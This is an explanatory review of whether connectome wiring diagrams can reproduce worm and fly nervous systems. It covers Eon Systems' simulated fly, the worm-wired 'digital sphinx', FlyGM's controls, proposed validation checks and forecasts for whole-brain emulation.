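Even if a model with real wiring outperforms one with shuffled wiring, the result can depend on how the unmeasured values were set. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, argues that modellers often tune these values until the network with real wiring works, then fault the shuffled network for failing with the same values. In a model of the fly's mushroom body, the real wiring beat a shuffled version by 0.09 under two ways of setting the values and lost by 0.09 under a third. The outcome depended on the share of active Kenyon cells that belonged to one subtype. Imaging puts that share at about 44%, and at that value the model with real wiring failed to learn at all. Liu attributes this failure to the model, not to the fly's wiring.

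Liu also tried a mirrored version of the wiring in Lappalainen's visual model. With the right parameters, the mirrored network can do the task nearly as well as the real one. Yet a common method of comparing networks rated the mirrored network worse than a spatially scrambled one in all 50 versions of the model. Training for ten times as long left the ranking unchanged, and at fifty times the ranking depended on when Liu measured it. Liu proposes tuning every network equally hard, keeping the unmeasured values within the limits set by experiments, and checking that the model still works within those limits. These results don't bear directly on Creamer's control, but it should be held to the same standard. They also weaken comparisons such as Shiu's, where the shuffled brain ran with a synaptic strength chosen for the real one.

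### The effectome, or wiring as a first guess

Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, propose mapping how strongly neurons affect one another in a living fly, which they call the effectome, using the wiring diagram to reduce the work. Researchers would stimulate neurons at random with light, record the resulting activity, and fit a linear model of the whole brain.

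If a laser stimulates only neuron A, at random times, then any part of neuron B's activity that follows the laser must come through A, because nothing else in the brain shares the laser's schedule. This rules out a hidden third neuron driving both A and B as the source of that activity.

The wiring then works as a prior, in the statistician's sense of a starting guess that evidence can move. Take a simple version, with made-up numbers. The synapse count suggests that A affects B with a strength of 0.3, give or take 0.1. A short experiment gives 0.7, give or take 0.2. The standard way to combine the two weights each by one over its squared uncertainty:

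$$\hat w = \frac{0.3/0.1^2 + 0.7/0.2^2}{1/0.1^2 + 1/0.2^2} = \frac{30 + 17.5}{125} = 0.38$$

The estimate stays near the value guessed from the wiring because the experiment is noisy. If a longer experiment again gives 0.7 but with an uncertainty of only 0.05, the same formula gives 0.62, because the measurement now has more weight than the guess.

In a fly, the wiring diagram greatly reduces the number of connections that must be estimated from recordings. Only 25.6 million of the male map's about 28 billion possible ordered pairs of neurons, roughly one in a thousand, share a synapse. Without the diagram, an experimenter would have to establish from noisy data that the other 99.9% have no direct effect. In simulations, Pospisil and colleagues found that using the diagram as a prior made estimation far more efficient, and that the method recovered a linear approximation to the activity of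 a more realistic, nonlinear network.

They also analysed the diagram to find which circuits should dominate the fly's activity, and found that each involves relatively few neurons. They conclude that many small, largely independent circuits generate the activity of the whole brain, so an experimenter could study them one at a time. This conclusion makes the project look feasible, but it is also the shakiest part, because it relies on connection strengths inferred from the wiring to plan experiments that are meant to measure those strengths. If gap junctions or modulators link the small circuits, the fly's brain will be harder to study piece by piece than the diagram suggests.

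A prior based on the wiring diagram can also mislead. It would set the initial estimate to zero for a pair like RID and URX in the worm, which communicate without a synapse, so detecting their connection would take more data than with no prior. It would also give the fly's APL neurons the wrong initial sign if it used the image-based prediction of their transmitter. Enough data corrects both errors, but nobody would know in advance which pairs need the extra data. Pospisil and colleagues have tested the method only on simulated brains, so there is no measured effectome yet.

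### An experiment that could decide it

The worm is the obvious animal to try this in, because its neurons have names and researchers can already stimulate and record most of those in the head. Creamer's study is close to the right design, but a decisive version would withhold more data from the models and test the rival models more fairly.

Researchers would collect the data much as Haspel and colleagues propose, stimulating neurons at random and then mapping the wiring of some of the same worms. Before fitting any model, they would set aside one group of neurons whose activity is never given to any model, a second group that nobody stimulates or silences until the end, and a batch of whole worms. They would then fit the same equations with the real diagram, with many shuffled diagrams in which each neuron keeps its number of connections, and with no diagram, putting equal effort into each.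 Finally, they would silence the second group of neurons in the worms they had set aside and compare the results with what each model had predicted.

If the model with real wiring came close to the worms' own reproducibility and the shuffled models fell well short, the recordings would have supplied the missing numbers, at least for the state the worms were in. Fitting the model separately to two halves of the data would show whether those numbers are unique. The two fits might give different synapse strengths but agree about the effects of silencing, in which case the differences would not matter for predicting activity. If they disagreed about silencing, the two-neuron problem would also be present in the full network.

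The other possible outcome is that predictions improve as recordings accumulate, then level off below the worms' reproducibility. More data of the same kind would then help little. The researchers could repeat the experiment in *unc-31* mutants, where most extrasynaptic signalling fails. If the model levelled off in normal worms but did much better in the mutants, that would point to the peptides missing from the model. If it levelled off at the same place in both, the more likely cause would be the equations, for example a linear model's inability to switch between states.

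## When does lifelike behaviour show that a nervous system has been reproduced?

Nobody has run that experiment. Most people who saw a simulated animal in 2026 judged it by whether it moved like a real one, which is an easier test. A video of a walking fly started a dispute over how useful that test is.

### Eon Systems' embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly's brain. In its video, a simulated fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean itself when virtual dust builds up, and then eats. The company's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross wrote that this was not "a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology" but "a copy of a biological brain", as Futurism quotes him. (Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, rewarding what works.)

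Eon's engineers, who include Philip Shiu, described the fly more modestly on 10 March in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). They had joined components that other researchers had published:

| Part | Origin | What it does in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | Shiu's 2024 model, built from the female brain's wiring | turns taste and touch into the firing of command neurons |
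| Vision | Lappalainen's model of the motion pathways | feeds activity into the brain model, with little effect on behaviour |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, with 87 joints, from an X-ray scan of a fly | supplies the physics of limbs, forces and contact |
| Leg movements | NeuroMechFly's controllers, slightly modified | produce the steps, after training to imitate walking flies |
| Links between brain and body | Eon's engineers, who chose the values by hand | set how strongly a touch excites neurons and how sharply their firing turns the fly |

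Every 15 milliseconds, the program updates the brain's response to the senses and passes the firing of a few neurons to the body's controllers. The neurons DNa01 and DNa02 steer, oDN1 sets the forward speed, another group starts the cleaning movement, and MN9 starts feeding. Most of these are descending neurons, of which a real fly has more than 1,000.

Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The comparison is reasonable, but the engine here is a set of controllers trained to copy real flies. In a living fly, the nerve cord does this job, and the map Eon used doesn't include it.

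The wiring therefore contributes the route from a taste or a touch to a few command neurons. Shiu's group had already shown those routes for feeding and grooming in the model without a body, so adding the body did not test them further. Wissner-Gross credited the brain model with 95% accuracy, in a passage that Human Progress reprinted. The model's agreement with experiments was 91%, and that figure covered only feeding and grooming (Троицкий вариант — Наука, *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?*, 2026).

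Outside researchers mainly objected that nobody could tell how much the wiring mattered. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus, who worked on the visual model Eon used, said any random network joined to the same body in this way might produce a walking fly, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. According to the article, Eon used reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon describes hand-chosen links and controllers trained by imitation.

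Outsiders can't check which description is right. Eon released code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body, which was the new part, as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted at the time. By mid-October the company had not published a peer-reviewed paper about the connection. Shiu told The Transmitter that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

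A blogger spent about three days trying to reproduce the fly by connecting Eon's brain code to NeuroMechFly. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes a fly that shuffled forward in small hops and turned slightly to the left. The walking came from direct stimulation of P9, a neuron that commands forward walking, although the blogger first thought that sugar was attracting the fly. Eon's description suggested that the company had done something similar. An attempt to trigger grooming made the front legs flail, possibly because the blogger's own code placed them wrongly. The attempt to reproduce the fly neither confirms nor refutes Eon's results, but it shows how much depends on the unpublished connection between brain and body.

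### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Bingni Brunton, one of the senior researchers behind the simulated walking rhythm in the fly's nerve cord, had started a demonstration of this problem in December 2025 and hurried to finish it after Eon's video came out. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, gave a fly's body the nervous system of a worm, as follows:

1. They simulated the worm's 302 neurons. Synapse counts set the strength of each connection and the sender's transmitter set its sign. They did not train this network at all.
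2. They used a virtual fly body with 42 actuators, which apply forces at the leg joints, and 148 sensors, which report the angles of the legs and body and how fast they are changing. Researchers at Janelia and DeepMind had built the body from microscope images of a female fly, as Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes.
3. They mixed the sensor readings at random and fed the mixtures to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, ignoring whether a given neuron normally detects touch, chemicals or posture.
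4. They added a decoder, a second network that compresses the activity of the worm's motor neurons into 16 numbers and converts these into commands for the fly's legs.
5. They trained the decoder by reinforcement learning to match the joint movements of real walking flies.

The fly walked with realistic joint angles and leg coordination. The worm's neurons also showed regular rhythms, but these came from the fly's legs, because each step changed the sensor readings in a regular cycle and those readings drove the neurons.

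A simplified case shows why this is enough. Suppose the legs are at phase $\varphi$ of a step and two of the worm's motor neurons happen to follow

$$m_1 = \cos\varphi, \qquad m_2 = \sin\varphi$$

Together, $m_1$ and $m_2$ identify each point in the step. A flexible decoder can therefore learn the right command for each leg joint $k$ as a function $F_k(m_1, m_2)$. Everything specific to a fly's walk is in the functions $F_k$, which training fitted to recordings of flies. The worm's wiring only has to pass on the timing, which many other networks could do equally well.

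Brunton and her colleagues concluded that a model can behave realistically without being biologically realistic, and that an unrealistic link between brain and body makes the whole model meaningless even if both parts are accurate. They also argued that an emulation must preserve the biological meaning of its components. The sphinx clearly doesn't preserve it, since a fly uses more motor neurons just to move its legs than a worm has neurons in total.

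*eLife* published the preprint with three reviews, which welcomed its warning but found gaps in the argument. The preprint states that a randomly connected network could replace the worm's wiring, but it doesn't test one. The first reviewer asked for the same training to be repeated with a random network, a shuffled version of the worm's wiring diagram and some other simple system. Without these controls, the sphinx shows that a fly's body can walk with the wrong brain, but not why.

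Two reviewers suspected walking is easy to reproduce because it is rhythmic. Worms undulate, so their wiring may already be good at producing or sustaining a rhythm, and a decoder that turned this rhythm into steps would act somewhat like a fly's nerve cord. The third reviewer expected the worm's wiring to be harder to adapt to visual navigation. The objection limits what the sphinx shows to walking and similar behaviours, though these include much of what people see in videos of simulated animals.

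The third reviewer also asked how the authors could have discovered that their model was useless if they had not known from the start. If they had used a fly's wiring and connected the senses correctly, the same video would have looked like a success. This problem is harder than the missing controls because it applies to every model whose makers believe in it.

In the sphinx, the whole route from the worm's motor neurons to the legs was trained, while Eon's engineers say they chose the links in their fly by hand and used ready-made controllers for the steps. In both cases, the visible walking comes mostly from a part that learned to imitate flies.

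### Does a fly's own wiring make a better controller?

The controls that the first reviewer wanted do exist for a related model, FlyGM, from Tsinghua University. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, built a controller for the Janelia body from the 2024 map of the female brain. Each neuron $v$ has a state $h_v$ made up of 32 numbers, which changes by the rule

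$$h_v(t+1) = f\Big(\sum_u W_{vu}\,h_u(t),\ \eta_v\Big)$$

$W_{vu}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $u$ to neuron $v$, negative if they are inhibitory. The descriptor $\eta_v$ is a set of numbers learned for each neuron, and $f$ is a small trained network that all neurons share. Another trained network converts the state of the brain's output neurons into commands for the body.

The group first trained FlyGM to copy an existing controller, an ordinary artificial neural network without biological wiring, and then improved it by reinforcement learning. They trained the alternative networks the same way. The table shows the error, in degrees, between the simulated fly's orientation and its target. The fly walked at 3 centimetres a second in every column except the first.

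| Controller | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight | Turning at 4 rad/s | Turning at 7 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiring, with synapse counts and signs | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Real wiring, all connections equal | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| Real wiring, all connections equal, no descriptors | 5.00 | 6.59 | 8.52 | 13.23 |
| Rewired, all connections equal | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
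| Random, all connections equal | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Ordinary neural network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

The real wiring did better than the rewired version in every condition, which is decent evidence that the fly's wiring is suited to controlling its body. But Jin and colleagues gave synapse counts and signs only to the real wiring. The fairer comparison is between the second and fourth rows, where the real wiring's advantage in the sharpest turn falls from 5.3 degrees to 2.6.

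The rewired fly still walks, but its error is two to three degrees larger when it walks straight. A viewer probably could not tell from a video of straight walking which version had the fly's wiring. The random network was the only one that failed badly, and it did so only in the sharpest turn.

FlyGM is also a poor model of the fly's nervous system, despite its good scores. A trained encoder compresses all the sensor readings into 32 numbers and sends the same 32 to every sensory neuron, so a smell receptor gets the same input as a touch receptor. FlyGM also treats glutamate as excitatory, a change that removed important inhibitory effects from Shiu's model. If the controller still works well, good control is not evidence that a model correctly identifies which connections excite and which inhibit.

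Jin and colleagues also found that classes of neuron, such as sensory and motor cells, behaved differently from one another in the trained network but much alike in the random network. They describe the patterns as consistent with experiments on flies, but did not compare them neuron by neuron with recordings.

### Flies that play video games

Many more people began experimenting with simulated flies in September 2026, after the release of the male map. On 6 September the engineer Alex Wormuth announced that he was training a network built from the map to play the shooting game Doom. According to Gizmodo (2026), each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, the resulting activity operates the controls, and damage to the player triggers two dopamine neurons as reinforcement. A day later Jessica Paquette posted a video of a simulated fly brain controlling Super Mario 64, in which Mario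 jumps and repeatedly bumps into walls.

Patrick Mineault looked for the code behind these projects and reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) that most of the demonstrations whose code he found did not show a full loop from sensing to movement. One developer acknowledged training a simulated fly so heavily on one track of Beat Saber, a rhythm game, that it could not play others. The fly hardly used its vision and had in effect memorised a sequence of movements. Other projects trained a flexible network on top of the wiring or adjusted the wiring itself through training, and Mineault thinks the connectome is "beside the point" in those cases.

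Wormuth's next project, Stonkfly, shows a bitcoin price chart to the simulated photoreceptors. If a neuron called DNp20 fires at least two more spikes a second on the right than on the left, and a neuron called DNpe017 fires at least once, the program proposes to buy. If the difference goes the other way, it proposes to sell. OKDiario's *Un ingeniero conecta un cerebro de mosca de 166.700 neuronas a Coinbase* (2026) reports that Wormuth calls this a designed interface, not a discovery of "buy neurons", and writes that nobody has shown the fly learning to trade profitably. Flies have no natural response to bitcoin prices, so no trade could be evidence for or against the model as a copy of a fly.

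A more careful hobbyist project connected the same wiring to a webcam and a small walking machine. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), its maker's account, explains that the machine's motion sensors drive the neurons for balance and leg position, and that the Doom and Mario systems lack this feedback from movement to the senses. But the two-motor machine is very different from a fly's body, and a fly's biology doesn't determine what the machine should do when a given neuron fires.

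### A model whose neurons match recordings

At the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting in Washington in November 2026, Mason McGill of Janelia presented a fly model that represents the links between nerves and body more carefully. McGill had worked on the visual model, and the new one extends its method to movement. The group has not yet released the model or published a peer-reviewed paper on it. These details come from a Chinese newspaper report, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许悦, 2026).

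The researchers used high-resolution images to reconstruct the body and how it moves, and connected it to the map of the nerve cord. They linked each of the 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that make it contract, and thousands of bristles and other receptors to the sensory neurons that carry their signals. In the sphinx, by contrast, signals were assigned to neurons at random.

When the group prompted the simulated fly to walk left or right, a set of descending neurons that adjust the gait became active in a pattern resembling recordings from living flies making similar movements. When the group activated these neurons while the simulated fly walked forward, it turned left or right.

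This is better evidence than a realistic walk, because the neurons have real counterparts whose activity biologists have measured. But the newspaper report doesn't specify how close the match is or whether the group kept the recordings out of training. It also doesn't mention a rewired control, so any network trained to turn the same body might show a similar pattern. Helen Yang of Oregon Health & Science University, who helped build the female map and was commenting on a model that was not her own, called the approach very promising and said she looked forward to trying it herself.

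### Checks that separate imitation from emulation

Several tests can identify the meaningless models the reviewer asked about. A model should fail them if its lifelike behaviour comes from something other than the nervous system it is supposed to reproduce.

| Check | What the modeller does | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Rewired control | shuffles which cells connect, keeping each cell's number of connections, and repeats all training; the behaviour should get clearly worse | that any wiring with similar statistics would do |
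| Random network | replaces the wiring with arbitrary connections or a simple oscillator; the behaviour should break down | that the trained parts need only some source of varied activity |
| Lesion | removes named neurons and compares the loss with what happens in the animal | that the body's controllers produce the behaviour whatever the brain does |
| Replay without senses | repeats recorded commands from a different starting point; the replay should fail where the live model succeeds | that the behaviour is a memorised sequence |
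| Match to unseen neurons | compares simulated activity with recordings that played no part in building the model | that the right movements come from the wrong internal activity |
| Untrained links to the body | connects neurons to muscles and sense organs by anatomy, without training the connection on behaviour | that the connection does the brain's work |

The sphinx would probably fail the first two checks, since its makers expect a random network to walk equally well. The same model with a fly's wiring in place of the worm's would also fail if the wiring made no difference. FlyGM passes both, at least on its error scores, although its sensory neurons all receive the same message. Passing therefore shows that the wiring is useful, but not that the model uses it as the fly does.

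A lesion test is informative only if the modeller removes specific cells, because deleting the entire brain stops nearly any simulated animal. By contrast, modWorm's prediction that worms without AVA neurons would crawl forward slowly could easily have been wrong. Eon's fly is worth testing the same way. If silencing a known interneuron in the grooming circuit stopped the cleaning movement in both the simulation and living flies, that would give the video some support, though mostly for the pathways that Shiu's group has already tested.

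The Beat Saber fly would fail the replay check, but the check alone is easy to pass. Minnick's simulated fly passed even though a hand-written rule, not the wiring, calculated which way it should turn. Passing shows that the senses influence the behaviour, but that influence may bypass the simulated neurons.

Comparing the model's activity with that of neurons left out of the fitting is a more demanding test, because a trained decoder can't compensate for wrong activity inside the network. But two networks with opposite connection signs can still produce identical activity, as in the earlier example of two neurons. Modellers would therefore also need to switch neurons on or off in both the simulation and the animal, and compare the effects on other neurons. The Janelia group has done something like this for turning, but reported the effects on movement and not on the rest of the network.

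The last check is currently the hardest to pass, because anatomy supplies only part of the connection between nerves and body. The map of the female fly's brain and nerve cord, published in *Nature* in June 2026, traces how the nervous system interacts with the rest of the body, which earlier maps left out, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. A modeller can use it to decide which neuron drives which muscle, but not how much force a spike produces. Choosing that force by hand avoids training but can still build the desired behaviour into the model. Eon's engineers suggest measuring how the firing of descending neurons changes a living fly's behaviour. Those measurements would replace some of the values they chose by hand.

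## Is the worm or the fly the better guide to larger brains?

A useful model of a mouse or human brain could follow its wiring diagram almost at once if mammals resemble the fly, but it may take decades if they resemble the worm. Forty years after the worm's wiring diagram appeared, the best simulated worms can crawl and back away from a touch. The fly's first whole-brain diagram and a model that correctly predicted much of its feeding and grooming both came out in 2024.

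Size can't explain the difference, because the fly has about 550 times as many neurons as the worm. Some of the difference comes from the worm's unusual biology, but a good deal comes from how much biologists already knew about flies and from the easier tests used on fly models.

### Why 302 neurons are harder than they look

Most worm neurons signal by graded voltage because they lack the sodium channels that produce spikes in other animals. Spikes are all-or-nothing, so the exact voltage in a model of a spiking cell hardly matters as long as the model crosses its threshold about as often as the real cell. In a graded cell, a change in voltage can alter how much transmitter is released, so errors in the modelled voltage pass on to the next cell.

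A modeller can't treat every worm neuron as graded, though. *C. elegans enteric motor neurons fire synchronized action potentials* shows that AVL and DVB, two neurons that control defecation, fire all-or-none spikes, and suggests that a spike in AVL triggers one in DVB through a gap junction. *Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models with generalization capability for non-spiking neurons* describes four electrical classes of recorded worm neurons, three of which do not spike.

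Graded signals are also harder to interpret from microscope recordings. According to *Reduced Ca2+ transient amplitudes may signify increased or decreased depolarization*, a weaker calcium signal can mean that a neuron's voltage rose either more or less than usual, depending on which modulator is acting on the neuron. Most of the worm's large data sets are calcium recordings.

Still, graded signalling is probably a minor part of the explanation. Photoreceptors in insects and vertebrates use it, and so do the hair cells of the mammalian ear, as *Active propagation of dendritic electrical signals in C. elegans* points out. One of the most successful models, the fly model of motion vision, consists entirely of non-spiking cells.

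The worm's small number of copies of each cell matters more. White's group sorted its 302 neurons into 118 classes, so a class has two or three members on average, often a left-right pair. Berg and colleagues sorted the male fly's 166,691 neurons into 11,691 types, or about 14 neurons per type. In the visual model the average is about 700.

If neurons of one type share their properties, a modeller has to find each value only once per type. The fly visual model has 734 free parameters for 45,669 neurons, or one for every 62 neurons. A model based on the 2011 worm diagram needs 2,708 connection strengths for 279 neurons, or almost ten per neuron. Sharing values between the left and right sides would roughly halve that number, but the worm model would still have about 300 times as many unknowns per neuron as the fly model.

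Sharing across cells of the same type helps most in the repeated columns of the fly's visual system, the source of the most detailed predictions about the fly. It helps less with types such as DNa02, which steers walking and has only one cell on each side, like many worm neurons. The fly also has about 100 times as many types as the worm has classes, so a complete model of the fly would need more measurements in total.

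Because the worm has so few neurons, many of them also have several functions. AVA, for example, takes part in both backward and forward movement, so silencing it does not reveal a single function. Fly neurons are often more specialised, though activating DNp09 can make a fly run or freeze, depending on the fly's state.

The worm's chemistry is also unusual. Zanichelli and colleagues report about 160 genes for neuropeptide precursors in the worm, compared with about 50 in the fly and 40 to 45 for the classical neuropeptides of the mouse brain. Biologists have not counted these genes the same way in each species, but the worm evidently relies heavily on peptides for an animal with so few neurons. Gap junctions account for nearly a fifth of the connections in its 2011 diagram. Nobody knows the share in the fly, where missing gap junctions have already caused simulations to fail.

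Biologists can seldom use electrodes to measure the worm's missing values. Fly neurons are also tiny, about 4 micrometres across, but according to *The use of Drosophila to study sleep impairments in stimulant use disorder*, researchers can make a chosen type of neuron glow, aim electrodes at it and record from several cells at once.

### What made the fly easier

One advantage of the fly is that the transmitter predicted from images usually indicates whether a neuron is excitatory or inhibitory, despite mistakes such as the one with the APL neurons. In the worm, even the correct transmitter is often not enough to determine this.

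Fly researchers can also target almost any cell type. They use the split-GAL4 system, in which two stretches of DNA each switch on half of a protein called GAL4. Only cells that make both halves have a working GAL4, which then turns on a gene the researchers have added. That gene might make the cell glow, or let light excite or silence it. Software uses a neuron's shape in the wiring diagram to find fly strains that target it.

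*Connectomes* gives the example of LT52, a type of visual neuron unknown before the brain map. Its connections suggested that it receives signals from the front legs and inhibits cells that steer the fly towards small moving objects. Researchers therefore proposed that LT52 stops a grooming fly from turning towards its own leg. They found a fly strain that targets the cell, and recordings showed that it responds more to the fly's own movement than to what the fly sees. Researchers have not yet done the decisive experiment, which is to silence LT52 during grooming.

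The third advantage is a long record of such experiments. It let modellers check the visual model against published recordings, and choose feeding and grooming circuits whose main neurons biologists already knew. Some of these data are useful even without a wiring diagram. Cowley and colleagues recorded 459 pairs of courting flies, silencing one of 23 types of visual neuron in the males of each experimental group. They trained a network on the males' behaviour, switching off the matching unit whenever a type had been silenced. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the units' predictions had a 35% correlation with the responses of real neurons, although the network's training included no neural recordings.

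The same record makes the fly models look better than they are, because modellers tend to start with questions that have known answers. Most published models have predicted simple functions that recordings had already explained, John Tuthill of the University of Washington says in The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*. In *How a tiny animal helps us improve brain simulations with AI*, Lappalainen (2024) recalls that his group first planned to model several visual tasks with complex synapses, and made its breakthrough after narrowing the project to motion detection and a simple synapse.

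More detailed tests in the fly have gone less well. Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin of Stanford compared connectome-based predictions with recordings from the medulla, a part of the visual system with at least 100 cell types. Cell types that shared some connections did not necessarily respond alike, and large neurons did not respond to proportionally large areas of the visual field, although many models assume they do. Clandinin told The Transmitter that the simulations may provide a "sketch" of what a region does but not the detail.

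The best worm model, modWorm, matched nearly all of its touch experiments, which is about as well as the fly models do on similarly easy tests. Much of the apparent gap between the two animals therefore comes from comparing results on the worm's hardest test, the signal atlas, with results on the fly's easier ones.

### What the fly lacks

The fly has no counterpart to the worm's signal atlas. One obstacle is that flies breathe through fine air-filled tubes, which run into the brain and scatter or distort light. Two-photon microscopes can see 600 to 800 micrometres into a mouse's brain, but they often fail beyond about 100 micrometres in an intact fly. After surgically removing the tubes, one group imaged the whole brain 28 times a second, but each point in its images was 10 micrometres deep, which is more than the width of most fly neurons' cell bodies.

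Time is another obstacle. At the worm atlas's rate of one neuron every 30 seconds, stimulating each of the male fly's neurons once would take 58 days, and the longest recordings from one fly add up to about 15 hours. Stimulating one cell type at a time would take four days, which researchers could divide among many flies. For a mouse, stimulating every neuron in the brain once would take more than 60 years.

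Pospisil and colleagues predict that small groups of cells dominate the fly brain's activity, so a fly atlas might not need every neuron. Each of the ten strongest patterns in their analysis involves only about 50 neurons. An earlier analysis of the worm's wiring also found that small groups dominate. This similarity is mild evidence that the two wiring diagrams are not fundamentally different, though both analyses infer activity from wiring instead of measuring it.

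There is also no model of the whole fly brain at rest, with every neuron active at its natural level. Such a model might avoid some of the errors in Shiu's and Minnick's models.

### What carries over to mice and humans

Mammals resemble the fly in some ways and neither animal in others:

| | Worm | Fly | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | 166,691 | 63 to 70 million in the brain |
| Main signal | graded voltage | spikes, with many graded cells in the visual system | spikes, with graded cells in the retina and ear |
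| What biologists can identify | every single neuron | types, and many single neurons | types only, with rare exceptions |
| Most neurons recorded at once | about half of the nervous system | tens of thousands | about 1 million, or 1% to 2% of the brain |

Repeated cell types are the main reason to expect the fly's advantages to carry over to larger brains. In a map of 1,188 excitatory and 164 inhibitory neurons from a mouse's visual cortex, different types of inhibitory cell tended to connect to different excitatory cells, according to The Transmitter. Modellers of mammalian brains already rely on such regularities. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes a widely used model of a small column of human cortex, in which about 80,000 neurons are grouped into only eight populations. Biologists have also measured the electrical properties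 of mouse cortical neurons much better than those of worm neurons.

But sharing values by type may fail where the wiring depends on learning. Two neurons of the same type in a mouse's cortex can have very different connections because of the animal's experience, and averaging those connections would erase the memory. Even in the fly's visual system, which depends little on learning, the model failed when it had only the connections between types, not between individual cells. The fly's closest equivalent to a learned network is the mushroom body, where the untrained simulation by Minnick and colleagues did badly.

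A mouse's synapses also keep changing as it learns, over a life of two to three years, while the longest neural recordings last hours. Mice have hundreds of different peptides, and researchers have sensors for only a few. Researchers also have no list of what each cortical neuron does to check a model against. In some evolutionarily older parts of the brain, though, biologists have found groups of cells that control breathing, drinking, aggression or parental care, so a modeller could test a simulation of those circuits much as Shiu tested feeding in the fly.

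The fly is therefore probably the better guide to how soon researchers could predict what a well-studied, largely innate mammalian circuit does. The worm is the better guide to how hard it would be to predict activity across the whole network, because it is the only animal in which anyone has systematically tested such predictions against single-neuron stimulation. Neither is much of a guide to simulating what a particular mouse has learned.

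Zanichelli and colleagues value the worm for a different reason. It may be the only animal in which researchers can add every biological detail and find out which ones matter. They also warn that the answers might not apply to mammals, partly because the worm relies heavily on signals outside its synapses.

### What each view predicts for the next animals

The larval zebrafish, a vertebrate with about 100,000 neurons, is the next test. It is transparent, so microscopes can record most of its brain at once. *Connectomes* already lists it among the animals with comprehensive new maps. The most useful map will come from a fish in which researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons for two hours before preserving its brain. In September 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected that map in about a year.

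Early results from the fish support both views. One group built a simple model from about 3,000 mapped neurons in one fish's brainstem, and it correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons follow eye position in 20 other fish. This resembles the fly's successes. Another model was trained to forecast activity across the brain without using any wiring. Training it on two other fish first did not improve its forecasts. This result is closer to the worm's difficulties with individual differences, though it comes from a single attempt.

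If the fly is the better guide, the new map should substantially improve forecasts of the recorded fish's activity using one set of values per cell type, and the same values should work in a second fish. If the worm is the better guide, the model should reproduce escape and eye movements but predict the strength of most other responses badly until researchers add gap junctions, peptides and each cell's own properties. The model should reproduce the reflexes in either case, so that result alone would not show which animal is the better guide.

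Researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex before tracing its wiring. If the fly is the better guide to this tissue, cell types and wiring together should predict most of a neuron's responses. If the worm is the better guide, a model would need separate values for individual cells and synapses.

### A like-for-like test

Researchers could compare the two animals directly by giving each the other's test.

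Modellers would give the worm the same kind of test as the fly. Decades of laser experiments could supply a list of pathways with known roles, like the one Minnick's group drew up for the fly, and the modellers would again set the pass marks in advance and include a rewired control. They would need to model cells with graded signals instead of spikes, but they would still use one strength for all synapses and, unlike modWorm's makers, they would not tune the input currents.

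The fly would get the test used on the worm. Researchers would stimulate one cell type at a time in a region where they can see single cells, such as the upper third of the brain, which one microscope has already imaged 8 to 12 times a second. They would pick the types at random, because a list of well-known neurons would favour the model. They would then score the model on the size of every response, as Randi's group did for the worm, and compare each score with how well repeated measurements in that animal agree.

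If the worm model passed about as many pathway tests as the fly model, and both predicted response sizes equally badly, the two animals would be about equally hard to simulate. The fly's apparent lead would come mostly from its easier tests. The results so far make this somewhat more likely than a clear lead for the fly. If the fly model stayed well ahead on both kinds of test, something in the fly's biology would have to explain the lead.

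Running the fly's half of the experiment twice would show whether repeated cell types explain the fly's advantage. One run would use the visual system, where a type can have hundreds of cells, and the other would use types such as DNa02, which have one cell on each side. If the model did well only in the visual system, the fly's advantage should extend to parts of a mammal's brain with many near-identical cells, such as the retina, but not necessarily to the rest.

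## What the delay implies for how long brain emulation would take

Two forecasts for the worm have already failed. In 2011, while planning Nemaload, Dalrymple told another LessWrong user that there was a 76% chance that a "complete functional simulation" of the worm's nervous system would exist by 8 June 2014, and a 99.8% chance that one would exist by 1 January 2020, according to the 2021 post *Whole Brain Emulation*.

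The first miss is unremarkable, because a forecaster who says 76% should be wrong about one time in four. The second is a serious error, because a 99.8% forecast should be wrong only one time in 500. Together, the two forecasts imply that if 2014 passed without a simulation, he would still have been 99.2% sure of one within the next five and a half years. He had estimated how hard the problem was but barely allowed for the work stopping, as it did after he left in 2012.

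The 2011 survey, by contrast, found no successful worm project and concluded that whole brain emulation was "probably hundreds of years" away. It is too early to check that forecast, but three small projects that never finished are weak evidence of how long a serious attempt would take.

In March 2026 Eon Systems set a target of emulating a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years, The Decoder reported. Wissner-Gross argued that once a simulated fly brain can sense and act in a loop, emulating a mouse brain is only a matter of scale, according to the Ukrainian site ITC.ua. Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading* calls the timeline ambitious, "to put it mildly", and compares it with the nine years researchers spent mapping mouse visual tissue.

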